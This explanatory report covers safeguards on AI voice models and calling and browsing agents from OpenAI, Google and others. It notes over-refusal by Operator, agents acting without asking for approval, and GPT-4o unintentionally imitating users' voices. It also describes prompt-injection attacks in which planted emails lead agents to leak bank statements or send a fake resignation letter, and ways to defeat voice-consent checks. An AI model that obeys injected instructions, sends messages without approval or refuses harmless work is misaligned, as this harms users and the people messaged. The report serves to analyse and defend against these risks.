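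Block, the payments company led by Jack Dorsey, has not yet released its speech model Dessa to the public. Dorsey announced it on October 23, 2026, and EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026) found no public release date on the project page. The page, Block's *Dessa*, invites a small group of safety researchers to look for "the risks we haven't anticipated." Block also gives safety as a reason for building the model, saying that a voice AI that cannot detect pain in a user's voice may keep talking regardless.

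Two features of Dessa would make a wider release hard to control. Block trained it entirely on recorded conversation, and its voice and personality emerge from the model itself, so there is no approved voice to check its output against. It also runs on a high-end laptop. If Block let people download it, it would be in the same position as Microsoft after releasing VibeVoice.

### How GPT-4o spoke without cloning

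Voice Engine needs a sample of the voice it copies, so OpenAI could prevent cloning by not letting users upload one. This did not work for GPT-4o, the model behind the voice conversations that ChatGPT introduced in 2024. GPT-4o takes in and produces audio with a single neural network, so every user who speaks to it gives it a sample.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports rare cases during testing in which the model unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's. In a recording that OpenAI published, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI linked some of the cases to very short or inaudible messages, such as when a user coughed or was driving with a lot of background noise. One possible explanation is that a model trained to continue a conversation sometimes continued the user's side instead of its own, but OpenAI reports only the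 correlation.

In these cases nobody had asked for an imitation, so training the model to refuse such requests would not have prevented them. OpenAI also trained the model on example answers spoken in the chosen preset voice, and added a classifier, a separate program that compares the model's speech with that voice while the model is talking and ends the conversation if they don't match. At launch there were four presets, all made with paid actors, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Advanced Voice AI for Subscribers*.

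Two measures describe how well such a classifier works:

**Precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms**

**Recall = correct alarms ÷ all real deviations**

OpenAI measured a recall of 1.0, meaning that the classifier caught every deviation in the test. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4 or 5 of every 100 alarms were false and interrupted harmless conversations. Recall matters more than precision for a safeguard against impersonation, because a missed imitation could harm a victim far more than a dropped conversation harms a user.

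The precision figure does not carry over to ordinary use, because precision depends on how common deviations are. OpenAI does not say how many clips of each kind it tested. If there were 1,000 in the wrong voice and 1,000 in the right one, a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier flagged all 1,000 wrong clips and about 42 of the right ones. At the same error rates, if 100 of a million conversations went wrong, the classifier would catch all 100 but also cut off about 42,000 normal conversations, so only about one alarm in 400 would be correct. The real false-alarm rate may be much lower, but OpenAI acknowledged that the system was disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary.

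A perfect recall score is also less informative without the size of the test. A classifier that misses nothing in 300 trials could still have a true miss rate as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI's test clips included other preset voices, human speakers, and cases where the model had picked up a voice from the prompt. The company counted only "meaningful" deviations and did not define the term.

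OpenAI handled speaker identification differently, training GPT-4o to refuse when a user asks who is speaking in a recording. Identifying a stranger this way would threaten their privacy. The model may still name the source of a famous quotation, so it can attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln, whoever reads it aloud. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one, and correct answers about quotations rose from 70% to 83%.

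So about one request in 50 was still answered when it should have been refused, and a persistent user can ask more than once. OpenAI also had anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety training less reliable. The refusal to identify speakers is therefore a mitigation. The limit on voices is closer to denial, because persuading GPT-4o to attempt an imitation does not affect the classifier, which still compares the audio with the preset voice.

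### GPT-Live

OpenAI replaced this system in July 2026 with GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. More than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new GPT-Live lets ChatGPT listen and speak at the same time*. In ChatGPT, the model again has a fixed set of voices and safeguards against imitating real people, as CMOtech US reported from the launch.

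OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that testers inside and outside the company tried to make the model misbehave. They worked without the outer layer of filters and monitors, and at first with a version that had no safety training. Some areas needed work, including sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. But the model's behavior on voice cloning and impersonation was "policy-compliant by default," and OpenAI focused on other areas.

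If a model does not imitate the people who talk to it even without safety training, it is safer in this respect than GPT-4o, which needed a classifier to catch imitations. But the evidence for GPT-Live is weaker, because OpenAI gave no figures on cloning, whereas it published precision and recall for GPT-4o. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many times the testers tried to clone a voice, in which languages, or with what kinds of recordings.

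OpenAI lets eligible customers reproduce a particular person's voice by giving GPT-Live-1 a recording of between 10 and 60 seconds, so the testers' finding can't mean that GPT-Live lacks this ability. The ability is available in the product sold to developers, but not to ChatGPT users. The finding is better read as a result about people who can only talk to the model.

### Enforcing a list and enforcing consent

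A system enforces a list of preset voices by comparing the audio it is producing with a stored reference recording. The user's stated intentions do not affect the result.

When a user uploads a 15-second voice sample and says the speaker agreed to have it cloned, the speaker is usually absent, and the sample can't confirm the claim. Companies therefore ask for a second recording of a spoken consent statement as evidence. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) offers example code for this check, which it calls a "voice consent gate." Requiring the statement stops the simplest fraud, uploading a clip from social media, because people almost never post recordings of themselves reading OpenAI's consent sentence.

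This check is weaker against a person with access to another cloning tool, who could use it to copy the young man's voice and have the copy read the sentence. If the sample comes from the same copy, the two recordings will match. Microsoft's blanks for names would not help, since a clone can speak any name. The AI company xAI, which sells cloning from about a minute of speech, has the speaker read a passphrase that it checks in real time. The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech* reports that xAI believes this makes it impossible to clone somebody else's voice. That seems too strong, because a fast enough cloning tool could read the passphrase as well.

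This weakness matters less than it appears to, because anyone who can beat the check in this way can already clone the victim's voice. They would gain only a better clone, or one connected to a more capable agent.

A cloned voice can be misused even when the speaker genuinely consented to its creation. An actor may agree to be the voice of a furniture shop's support line, and an employee of the shop may then use that voice for something else. The actor's recording proves only that he agreed to the creation of the voice. Someone might also read the consent sentence under pressure from a relative, or without understanding it. OpenAI's eligibility review partly addresses these problems, since the company at least knows which organization to hold responsible. The review probably does more to prevent abuse than the recording does, although OpenAI publishes too little about the review to be sure.

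A fixed list avoids these questions but denies a real voice to people with good reasons to use one. The patient at Lifespan could have used a preset voice, but not her own. Voices made from descriptions fall between these two cases. OpenAI can easily check that an agent is using the voice its customer created, but it again needs judgement to decide whether that voice sounds too much like a real person.

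### Scams told in a stranger's voice

A list of preset voices prevents only scams that depend on a familiar voice. A caller who pretends to be from a bank's fraud department, a tax office, a courier or a technical support line doesn't need a familiar voice, because the victim doesn't know what the real staff sound like. The callers in the ViKing experiment were also strangers, and many volunteers still gave them the information they wanted.

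Impersonation of strangers may also be the larger problem. In the FBI's 2025 figures, AI-related losses to fake officials and fake technical support were about five times the losses to distress scams, although not all of this fraud happened by phone. A developer that offers only preset voices should not assume it has dealt with most phone fraud.

In the harm calculation, a ban on cloning lowers the success rate of calls from a supposed grandson but not of calls from a supposed bank. Better preset voices could even make the bank calls more successful. Croucher argues that a robotic voice used to be a safety feature because people could tell at once that nobody was there. A warm voice that might reassure an elderly person who phones a health line would also disarm her if a scammer used it, even if it wasn't cloned from anyone.

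OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was in a study with more than 3,800 participants. Recorded clips of the model shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips of a human speaker, and live conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. Based on these results, OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as low. The study measured changes in political opinion, so it is weak evidence about fraud, where a scammer needs only one password or transfer.

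Labeling AI-generated audio does little to help the person who receives a call. OpenAI tells developers to inform listeners that a voice is AI-generated, but scammers will not comply. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the company has watermarked supported GPT-Live audio since July 31, 2026, and its public verification tool can detect the watermark in audio files. This could help investigators trace a scam afterwards, but someone answering the phone has no file to check and would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

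OpenAI checks what GPT-Live's users say and what the model answers, and it can interrupt or end a conversation that looks unsafe. These checks may catch an agent that asks outright for a password. They will be less likely to catch one that reports a suspicious payment and asks the customer to confirm a few details, because a real bank's agent might say the same thing in the same preset voice. To tell the two apart, OpenAI would have to know whether the agent was really calling for the bank.

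## Google's automated calls to businesses

Google places automated calls to businesses itself, so it knows who each call is for. A user asks for a price or a booking, Google looks up the number, and its agent announces that Google is calling. Google has offered these calls in some form since 2018, and they are the main example of outbound calling that a developer approved with mitigations. Google also denies part of the capability, because the agent calls only businesses.

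### Duplex and the promise to disclose

*Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) presented Duplex, a system that carried out everyday tasks by phone in natural conversation. At Google's developer conference that May, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of Duplex talking to businesses in a human-sounding voice, with "ums." Fortune (2019) reported that Duplex recorded these conversations and did not identify itself to the restaurant hosts and salon receptionists who answered.

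A receptionist who unknowingly takes a genuine booking from a machine loses no money, but she has no chance to decide whether to talk to one or to object to the recording. A voice that uses filler words and passes for human is also useful for fraud.

After the conference, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself at the start of each call so that businesses would "understand the context," and said it would experiment with how to do this. When a small group of Pixel phone owners received Duplex that November, a recorded test call still raised concerns about transparency, according to The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* (2018).

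The promise did not specify the announcement's wording. An announcement can reveal that the caller is a machine, which company runs it, whom it is calling for, and that it is recording. According to Thubron's *Hate calling businesses?*, calls from Google Search since 2025 have opened by announcing that an automated system from Google is calling on behalf of a user. A newer version on Pixel phones also gives the user's name and mentions the recording.

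### From the request to the report

A call from Google Search starts with an ordinary search and runs as follows.

1. The user searches for something like "pet groomers near me" and taps "Have AI check pricing."
2. Google asks what kind of pet it is, which services the user wants and when, and whether to reply by text or email.
3. Google writes a summary of the request, which the user checks and submits.
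4. Google selects businesses that already appear in the local results and match the user's criteria.
5. The agent calls them, makes its announcement, and asks about price and availability.
6. Google sends the user a single summary of the answers, usually within about 30 minutes.

PYMNTS's *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search* describes the first three steps, and Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* describes the selection and timing. 9to5Google (2025) reported that when the user wants a product, a Gemini model chooses which stores to call and suggests questions. The user doesn't dial a number or speak to anyone.

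Google first tried the automated calls in early 2025, with auto shops and nail salons. *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search* (Stein, 2025) announced a general release in 45 states on July 16, 2025. On November 13, 2025, Google added calls to stores about stock, prices and promotions, starting with electronics, toys, and health and beauty products. In April 2026 it brought the calls to AI Mode, its conversational form of search, according to jetstream.blog.

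According to PPC Land, Google announced automated calls to home repair, beauty and pet care businesses on May 19, 2026, with a US rollout over the summer. Pet grooming was already among Google's examples in July 2025, so home repair was the main addition. In November 2026, Google extended calling to Ask Maps, an AI feature in Google Maps (Southern, 2026, *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses*), and to the task mode of its Gemini app.

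### What each limit prevents

Google sets out most of its limits on a help page for businesses. It gives reasons for only some of them, so some of the harms in this table are inferred.

| Limit | Harm it addresses | Reason Google gives |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses only | Fraud against private people, and harassment | None |
| Set purposes | Requests for passwords, money or personal details | None |
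| Opening announcement | Deception about who or what is calling | Businesses should understand the context (2018) |
| Opt-out | Calls the business doesn't want | None |
| Cap on repeat calls | Staff answering the same question all day | Less disruption |
| No calls late at night or early in the morning | Waking an owner whose business line is a mobile phone | Less disruption |
| Recording and monitoring | Errors and misuse that nobody notices | Quality assurance |
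| Five excluded states | Breaking state law | Respect for state and local laws (2019) |

The first two limits do most to prevent fraud. A user cannot have the agent call a private individual, such as a grandparent, and the agent has no reason to ask anyone for bail money. Google lists only five purposes for customer-related calls: booking an appointment, checking a restaurant's wait time, confirming a price or the availability of a product or service, checking opening hours, and checking stock of items in demand. A business would normally give any caller this information.

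The announcement addresses the objection from 2018 but protects less well against fraud. In the ViKing experiment, recognizing the caller as an AI apparently did not stop many people from disclosing information. A scammer can also claim to be Google's automated system, and a business that often gets genuine calls from it may be more likely to believe the claim. Google's help page links to advice on fraudulent calls.

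Businesses receive the calls unless they opt out. In 2019, The Verge's *How to opt out of automated Google Assistant calls to your business* criticized Google for automatically including any business with a Google business page. An owner can now turn off the calls in the business's Google profile or tell the agent "Please stop calling my business." Asking during the call is easier for an owner who never looks at the profile, but it works only if the agent understands.

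The Decoder pointed out that opting out of the calls could become a disadvantage if many people start using the service. This makes the choice to opt out less free, because a groomer who declines the calls may lose customers to one who accepts them.

Google limits how often it calls a business for the same information. This matters because 50 calls can be just as disruptive when each was requested by a different user. Google also limits how many calls each user can request, with a higher limit for subscribers to its paid AI plans. The per-user limit probably controls Google's costs as well as abuse, since paying for a subscription doesn't make a user less likely to request unnecessary calls.

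Google tells businesses that it monitors and records the calls, but doesn't say whether a person listens live. Google also makes automated calls to check the details in its own listings. It says that a live supervisor monitors these calls and that any resulting change to a listing is reviewed, which can take five business days. The extra care makes sense because a misheard closing time would mislead everyone who looked up the shop, whereas mishearing a price in an ordinary call misleads only one user.

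### The excluded states

Google does not offer the calls in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska. These states were excluded at the July 2025 launch and were still excluded when calling reached the Gemini app (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). In March 2019 Duplex was also unavailable in Kentucky and Texas.

A Google spokesperson told Fortune in 2019 that the company wanted to "carefully respect local/state laws" and was working toward full coverage. The spokesperson did not name the laws, but they may be state restrictions on machines that dial a number and play a message. Indiana and Minnesota, for example, generally require either the recipient's prior consent or a live operator who asks for it before the message plays. Using a live operator would defeat the purpose of an automated call. Lawmakers wrote these restrictions with recorded messages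 in mind, so they may not cover an agent that holds a conversation, but Google may not want to test the question in court.

These exclusions are a denial based on geography. We can infer little from them about how dangerous Google thinks the calls are, because receptionists are no easier to deceive in Nebraska than in Iowa.

### Dialing for a user and speaking for a user

Gemini can also place calls in which the user does the talking. According to Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, users can ask it to call a contact, a business or any phone number, and "call my sister" works if Gemini knows who the sister is. This saves the user from looking up the number. The sister hears the user's own voice, as she would if the user had dialed by hand, so the feature adds almost no risk of impersonation.

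Google began testing "Call for me," the feature that speaks for the user, on Pixel 11 phones in September 2026. According to *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026), Gemini shows the number it will call and the information it will share, and the user has to approve the call. Gemini then calls from the user's own phone number. The user can follow a live transcript, listen in, or take over. If the user takes over, Gemini announces the change before it leaves the call.

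This gives the user more control than a call from Search, where Google sends only a summary afterwards. It also makes the user easier to trace, because the business sees the user's number and hears their name. Google limits the number of calls per day and does not allow emergency calls, telemarketing, financial transactions or sharing passwords, card details or health information.

"Call for me" only calls businesses, but that may change. *Forget booking restaurant reservations* (Schenck, October 2026) reports finding unreleased screens for calls to personal contacts, with "Mom" and "John" as examples. Gemini would mostly deliver messages or ask simple questions, and recipients could apparently opt out. Features in unfinished code often never reach users. If Google released this one, it would give up the limit that most protects private people and would have to rely more on the announcement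 and on what the agent refuses to say.

### Why a narrow purpose makes the safeguards work

In a call from Search, Google controls the number, the purpose of the conversation and the caller's identity, all of which a scammer needs to control. The user supplies only details, such as the breed of dog or the preferred day. This design prevents most of the fraud, which leaves less for the other safeguards to prevent.

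A narrow purpose also makes misuse easier to recognize. If an agent is supposed to ask what a nail trim costs, a request for an account number is plainly wrong, and a simple filter or a human reviewer could spot it. The same request might be normal from a bank's agent. Monitoring is therefore much harder for developers that let customers choose their own numbers and scripts. OpenAI has set its own limits on whom its agents may contact.

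A user could still book tables he doesn't intend to use, or a shop owner could keep a competitor's staff busy with questions about prices. Such abuse does real harm, but the harm is small compared with the theft of someone's savings. Suppose, with invented figures, that an average call is worth $1 and a fake booking costs a restaurant $50. The calls then do more good than harm as long as fewer than one in 50 is a fake booking. For scam calls, the stricter estimate of the break-even point was one in 1,900.

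Limiting automated calls to businesses isn't a perfect safeguard either, because many self-employed people use one phone for work and family, and someone might register a private number as a business. Google's November 2026 release addresses the second problem by letting Gemini call only verified US businesses, according to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026).

### From preset errands to free text

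Technical limits at first forced Google to keep the purpose of the calls narrow. Early versions of Duplex learned each type of call from examples in the same field, so a system trained on restaurant bookings needed many new examples before it could handle another line of business. *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Google's calling system now runs on its Gemini 4 models and accepts requests in the user's own words. Google could therefore let the system talk about almost anything, so any limit on its purpose is now Google's choice.

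*Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced the new service on November 17. In one example, Gemini called two car dealerships at the same time, waited on hold, booked a service appointment and added it to Woodward's calendar, all in under five minutes. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) adds that Gemini immediately disclosed that it was an AI.

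Before each call, the user sees the number and the information Gemini plans to share, and can list acceptable alternatives, such as a table at 7:30 instead of 7:00. If the business proposes something outside this plan, Gemini ends the call and reports back. Gemini cannot give a card number or pay a deposit over the phone, although the same task mode can pay on websites with digital tokens that stand in for the card. This limit protects the user more than the business, because the agent has no card details to give a dishonest employee who asks for them.

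In July 2025 users chose from options such as "bath" or "nail trimming," so they had no way to request a scam, but free text lets them try. A user might ask Gemini to call a pharmacy, claim to be acting for a patient, and find out which prescriptions are ready. Calling only verified businesses and disclosing that the caller is an AI would not prevent this. The restrictions Blake lists for the Pixel version cover what Gemini gives out, not what it asks for. Google may well block such a request in other ways, but the safeguard would then be a model's judgement about the user's purpose. Google has therefore moved from denial toward mitigation in limiting what calls are for, though it still controls which numbers Gemini can call and the announcement that it is an AI.

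### Complaints, errors and misuse

The recorded objections from the business side are mostly about nuisance and competition. Thubron expected owners to worry about a stream of inquiries that never lead to bookings. Retail Insider describes how an AI caller reduces each business to a few comparable answers. An owner who says she has to check the price may look worse in the summary than one who quotes a figure immediately, and she usually can't find out why she lost the customer. Tradespeople who give honest quotes only after seeing the job, as many roofers do, could suffer most.

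Businesses can also hang up. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reports that some did so when they realized they were talking to Meta's Muse. Meta then tried having human contractors make some of the calls, but gave this up after privacy concerns and problems with call center operators. Disclosure therefore hurts the developer, because the agent fails to complete its task whenever a business hangs up. A company under pressure to raise its agent's success rate has a reason to shorten the disclosure, make it vaguer or move it later in the call.

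Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* reported more than a million completed bookings and over 3 million updates to business listings. Google did not tell The Verge in 2019 how often it placed Duplex calls, so outsiders could not calculate a failure rate. Google acknowledges that Gemini's task mode still makes mistakes, and GeekRadar notes that Google's November 2026 research post gives no success rate for bookings in noisy restaurants.

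None of these accounts describes a fraud committed through Google's calls. This is only weak evidence that the limits work, because Google holds the recordings and a restaurant whose guests don't turn up has little reason to suspect a malicious booking.

### The New Hampshire calls and the FCC ruling

Google controls the recipients, script, voice and caller identity in its automated calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, controlled all four in a set of calls he commissioned in January 2024, which let him impersonate President Joe Biden. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded message in a clone of Biden's voice urging them to save their votes for November. The caller ID falsely showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

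On February 8, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices count as "an artificial or prerecorded voice" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use such a voice in calls to mobile phones and homes, except in emergencies and some other cases. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

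The ruling allows AI calls made with consent, and it applies the same requirement to preset voices as to cloned ones. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, and the fine was not based on the ruling. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state criminal charges in June 2025.

The ruling gives Google a legal reason, as well as a safety reason, to call only businesses, because the consent requirement generally does not cover calls to ordinary business landlines. But it does cover calls to mobile phones, which many small businesses use. Google might argue that an owner who publishes a number for customers has agreed to calls from customers' agents. The FCC's ruling did not settle that question, and since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, federal trial courts no longer have to follow the agency's reading of the act when people sue.

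Consent and disclosure are separate duties. FCC rules require callers who use an artificial voice to identify, at the beginning of the message, the business or person responsible for the call. These rules long predate the ruling and do not require the caller to mention AI. In August 2024 the FCC proposed adding that requirement. Since January 2025, California has required automated callers to tell people when a prerecorded message uses an artificial voice.

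Utah's disclosure law fits Google's calls poorly. It requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI if a consumer clearly asks, but Google's AI calls businesses on behalf of consumers. The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since August 2, 2026, it has required providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and those people would include a receptionist who answers one of Google's calls. But Google offers the calls only in the United States, where its announcement that the caller is automated goes further than the FCC's identification rule requires.

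## What OpenAI's personal agents may not do

Google decides what its agent may call about, but a personal agent has no fixed purpose. The user gives it a goal and access to some accounts, and it works out the steps, which may include writing to other people. OpenAI has released three such agents: Operator in January 2025, ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and dots in September 2026. Dots can email strangers from the user's account but cannot text them, and OpenAI has not announced a way for dots to phone anyone.

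OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) and *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describe the limits on the first two agents, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe many of the limits on dots.

| | Operator | ChatGPT agent | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused outright | Bank transactions, trading stocks, other high-stakes decisions | Account transfers, gambling, buying regulated goods, searching for private personal data | Whatever OpenAI's general usage policies forbid |
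| Needs the user | Approval for purchases, emails and deletions; supervision on email sites | Approval for purchases, emails and changes to file permissions; supervision on email and banking sites | Approval for sensitive actions; the user chooses what else a dot may do alone |
| Left out at launch | Access for all but a limited group | ChatGPT's memory, most network access for running code | Texting, users under 18, Pro subscribers in much of Europe |

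### Operator

Operator used a web browser much as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving a cursor and typing. It could therefore do most things a website allows, including sending email, without OpenAI building a separate tool for each.

OpenAI graded tasks by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it. It trained Operator to refuse the riskiest tasks and to ask the user before completing others. It also added a "watch mode" on sites where a mistake could be serious, such as email services, which paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

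OpenAI also barred users from having Operator impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right, or mislead people about the extent to which they were dealing with an agent. It planned to enforce these rules partly by reviewing activity and acting against offenders, which helps little if the recipient has already answered a deceptive message.

In OpenAI's tests, Operator refused 97% of harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods, and 94% of high-risk tasks, such as bank transactions. This caution also made it refuse more harmless requests. In a test for such mistaken refusals, Operator passed 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

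To measure unintentional mistakes, OpenAI gave 100 ordinary tasks to a version of the agent without safeguards. The agent made 13 errors, eight of which were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

Confirmations work only if the agent asks for them. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, averaged over 20 kinds of action. If that rate held for email, Operator would send about eight of every 100 messages without asking the user first.

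### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an agent to go through their email, and a message written by an attacker misleads the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker.

The attack is hard to prevent because a language model receives both the user's request and the contents of the email as text. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions."

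An agent that follows injected instructions can also deceive other people. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an attack on the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent found a planted email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. The letter came from the user's real account, so the chief executive had little reason to doubt it. A scammer could use the same method to ask someone's relatives for money, without cloning a voice or stealing a password.

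OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios. Without safeguards, it was susceptible to 62% of them. Written instructions to the model reduced this to 47%, and the full set of training and other changes to the model reduced it to 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI judged only one of these truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it. All 31 scenarios had worked on some earlier version of the model, so the 23% figure does not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. It also does not cover attacks invented after the test.

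*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find new prompt injection attacks. But the company says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'."

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and connections to accounts such as Google Drive. This made prompt injection more dangerous, because an agent can collect private information with one tool and send it out with another.

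OpenAI responded partly by withholding abilities. It turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so an injected instruction could not extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user. It also restricted the terminal to downloading images and certain datasets. OpenAI seldom gives its reason for a denial, but it did here, and it said it might revisit both decisions.

OpenAI ran several of the same tests on ChatGPT agent and two versions of Operator, the original and a later one built on its o3 model. Higher scores are better in every row.

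| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before an action that needs approval | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Does not leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Does not fetch private data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

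The newest agent was the best at ignoring stray instructions but worse than the later Operator on every other test. It failed a third of the time on the test in the last row. The tests covered the model without its monitors and filters, so the complete product should have done better.

For the most sensitive actions, ChatGPT agent asked for approval 99.9% of the time on high-stakes messages and 100% of the time on financial transactions. OpenAI considers the 91% figure an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct responses as failures.

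### Dots

A dot keeps working after its user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it runs on a computer hosted by OpenAI, where it can browse the web, and that users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide, including the European countries left out at launch (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

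A dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI withheld access to memory from ChatGPT agent at its launch, so an attacker who takes control of a dot may have more to steal than one who took control of ChatGPT agent then.

OpenAI has also relaxed supervision. Watch mode required the user to be present, which would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to work while its user is away. The change began before dots, in August 2026, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced that ChatGPT Work, the company's agent for longer tasks, could act on some signed-in websites while the user stepped away.

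OpenAI relies on user approvals for dots, and on checks that work without the user present. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their own preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. For example, if a dot finds a price cut on a television its user recently bought, it can look up the shop's price-match policy, but it needs the user's approval to start a refund request.

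This gives users more control but also more chances to make mistakes. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* made a similar criticism of ChatGPT agent, which left users to weigh the trade-offs when deciding what information to provide. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI advised people to give agents specific instructions instead of broad access and vague directions. OpenAI promotes Dots as finding ways to help before the user asks, which encourages something closer to the opposite of that advice.

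### Texting only the user

At launch, users could reach their dots through ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, with texting to come later, according to *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026). OpenAI began offering texting to US subscribers on the Pro plan on October 28, 2026. It works through iMessage on iPhones and RCS, a newer replacement for SMS, on Android phones.

A dot can text only its own user, and nobody else can text the dot. The dot can start the conversation. Sood (2026), in *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade*, gives the example of a dot that texts its user when the price of a product drops.

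This is the clearest partial denial in the three products. OpenAI released texting but removed contact with other people, which prevents two kinds of harm:

- A dot cannot text strangers. A scammer cannot use one to send thousands of messages posing as a bank, and an attacker who takes over someone's dot cannot use this channel to text their family.
- Strangers cannot text a dot. Someone who learns its number cannot send it instructions or a message with a prompt injection inside.

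The feature also gives the dot no access to the user's other text conversations. This protects the user's accounts as well as their privacy. Banks and email providers often send login codes by text, and an attacker who controlled a dot that could read those codes might get into the accounts.

OpenAI does not explain in its release notes how it enforces the limit. The simplest design would be a messaging service that connects each dot to one phone number, so that a dot could not text any other number even if someone persuaded the model to try. The limit also blocks honest uses, such as texting a plumber to ask when he is coming or telling a friend that the user is running late.

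The limit covers only texting. Dots can send email through the accounts their users connect, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). A stranger's dot could therefore still email the grandmother it cannot text. If someone hijacks her grandson's dot and uses it to email her from his own account, she has even less reason to suspect the message.

Strangers can also still get instructions to an agent by emailing its user. In ChatGPT Work, a new Gmail message can start a task the user set up in advance, but any action that needs approval waits for the user.

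Texting also creates risks of its own. Anyone holding the user's unlocked phone can give orders to the dot. A scammer can pretend to be the dot and text the user a link, and a user who is used to getting price alerts from the dot may well tap it. OpenAI can't prevent this by controlling whom its dots text, because the scammer's message doesn't come from a dot.

### Whether dots can place calls

OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, mentions that users can talk to their dots in a voice call. Between the launch and October 30, OpenAI's release notes did not announce that dots could phone other people, such as a restaurant or a relative, and they give no reason for leaving this out. When OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers in December, it listed five everyday uses, none of which mentions a phone call.

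OpenAI may be preparing to add calls to ChatGPT. *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that unreleased code in the Android app requests permission to place calls from the user's phone. The code also requests permission to look up contacts, read the call history, and read and send texts. It mentions using a dot as the phone's assistant but does not show whether dots could make calls. OpenAI may never release any of these features.

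As of early December 2026, OpenAI has not announced calling for dots, and the reason can only be inferred. It may worry about fraud or the US consent rules for calls in an artificial voice, or it may not have finished the feature. Given the unreleased code, a delay is more likely than a decision against calling in principle. If OpenAI also released the texting part of that code, ChatGPT could text strangers from the user's own number, and the limit on dots' texting would protect much less.

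Other companies already offer the missing ability to make phone calls. The press release *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026) announced a calling service that works inside ChatGPT. *Hai AI phone call assistant* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a second service, Hai Call, which is advertised as working with dots but is still in testing, with a waiting list. Both services ask the user to approve each call, and Hai Call says it tells the recipient that the caller is an AI.

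These descriptions and safeguards are the vendors' own. If Hai Call works as advertised, a dot can have a call made even though OpenAI has not given it a phone line. OpenAI could prevent this by controlling which services its agents can connect to.

### Muse and Claude for Chrome

Unlike OpenAI, Meta lets its agent Muse phone businesses, though in November LiveNews.co.nz still described the feature as a pilot. Meta therefore had to deal with people who hung up on an AI, a problem OpenAI has so far avoided.

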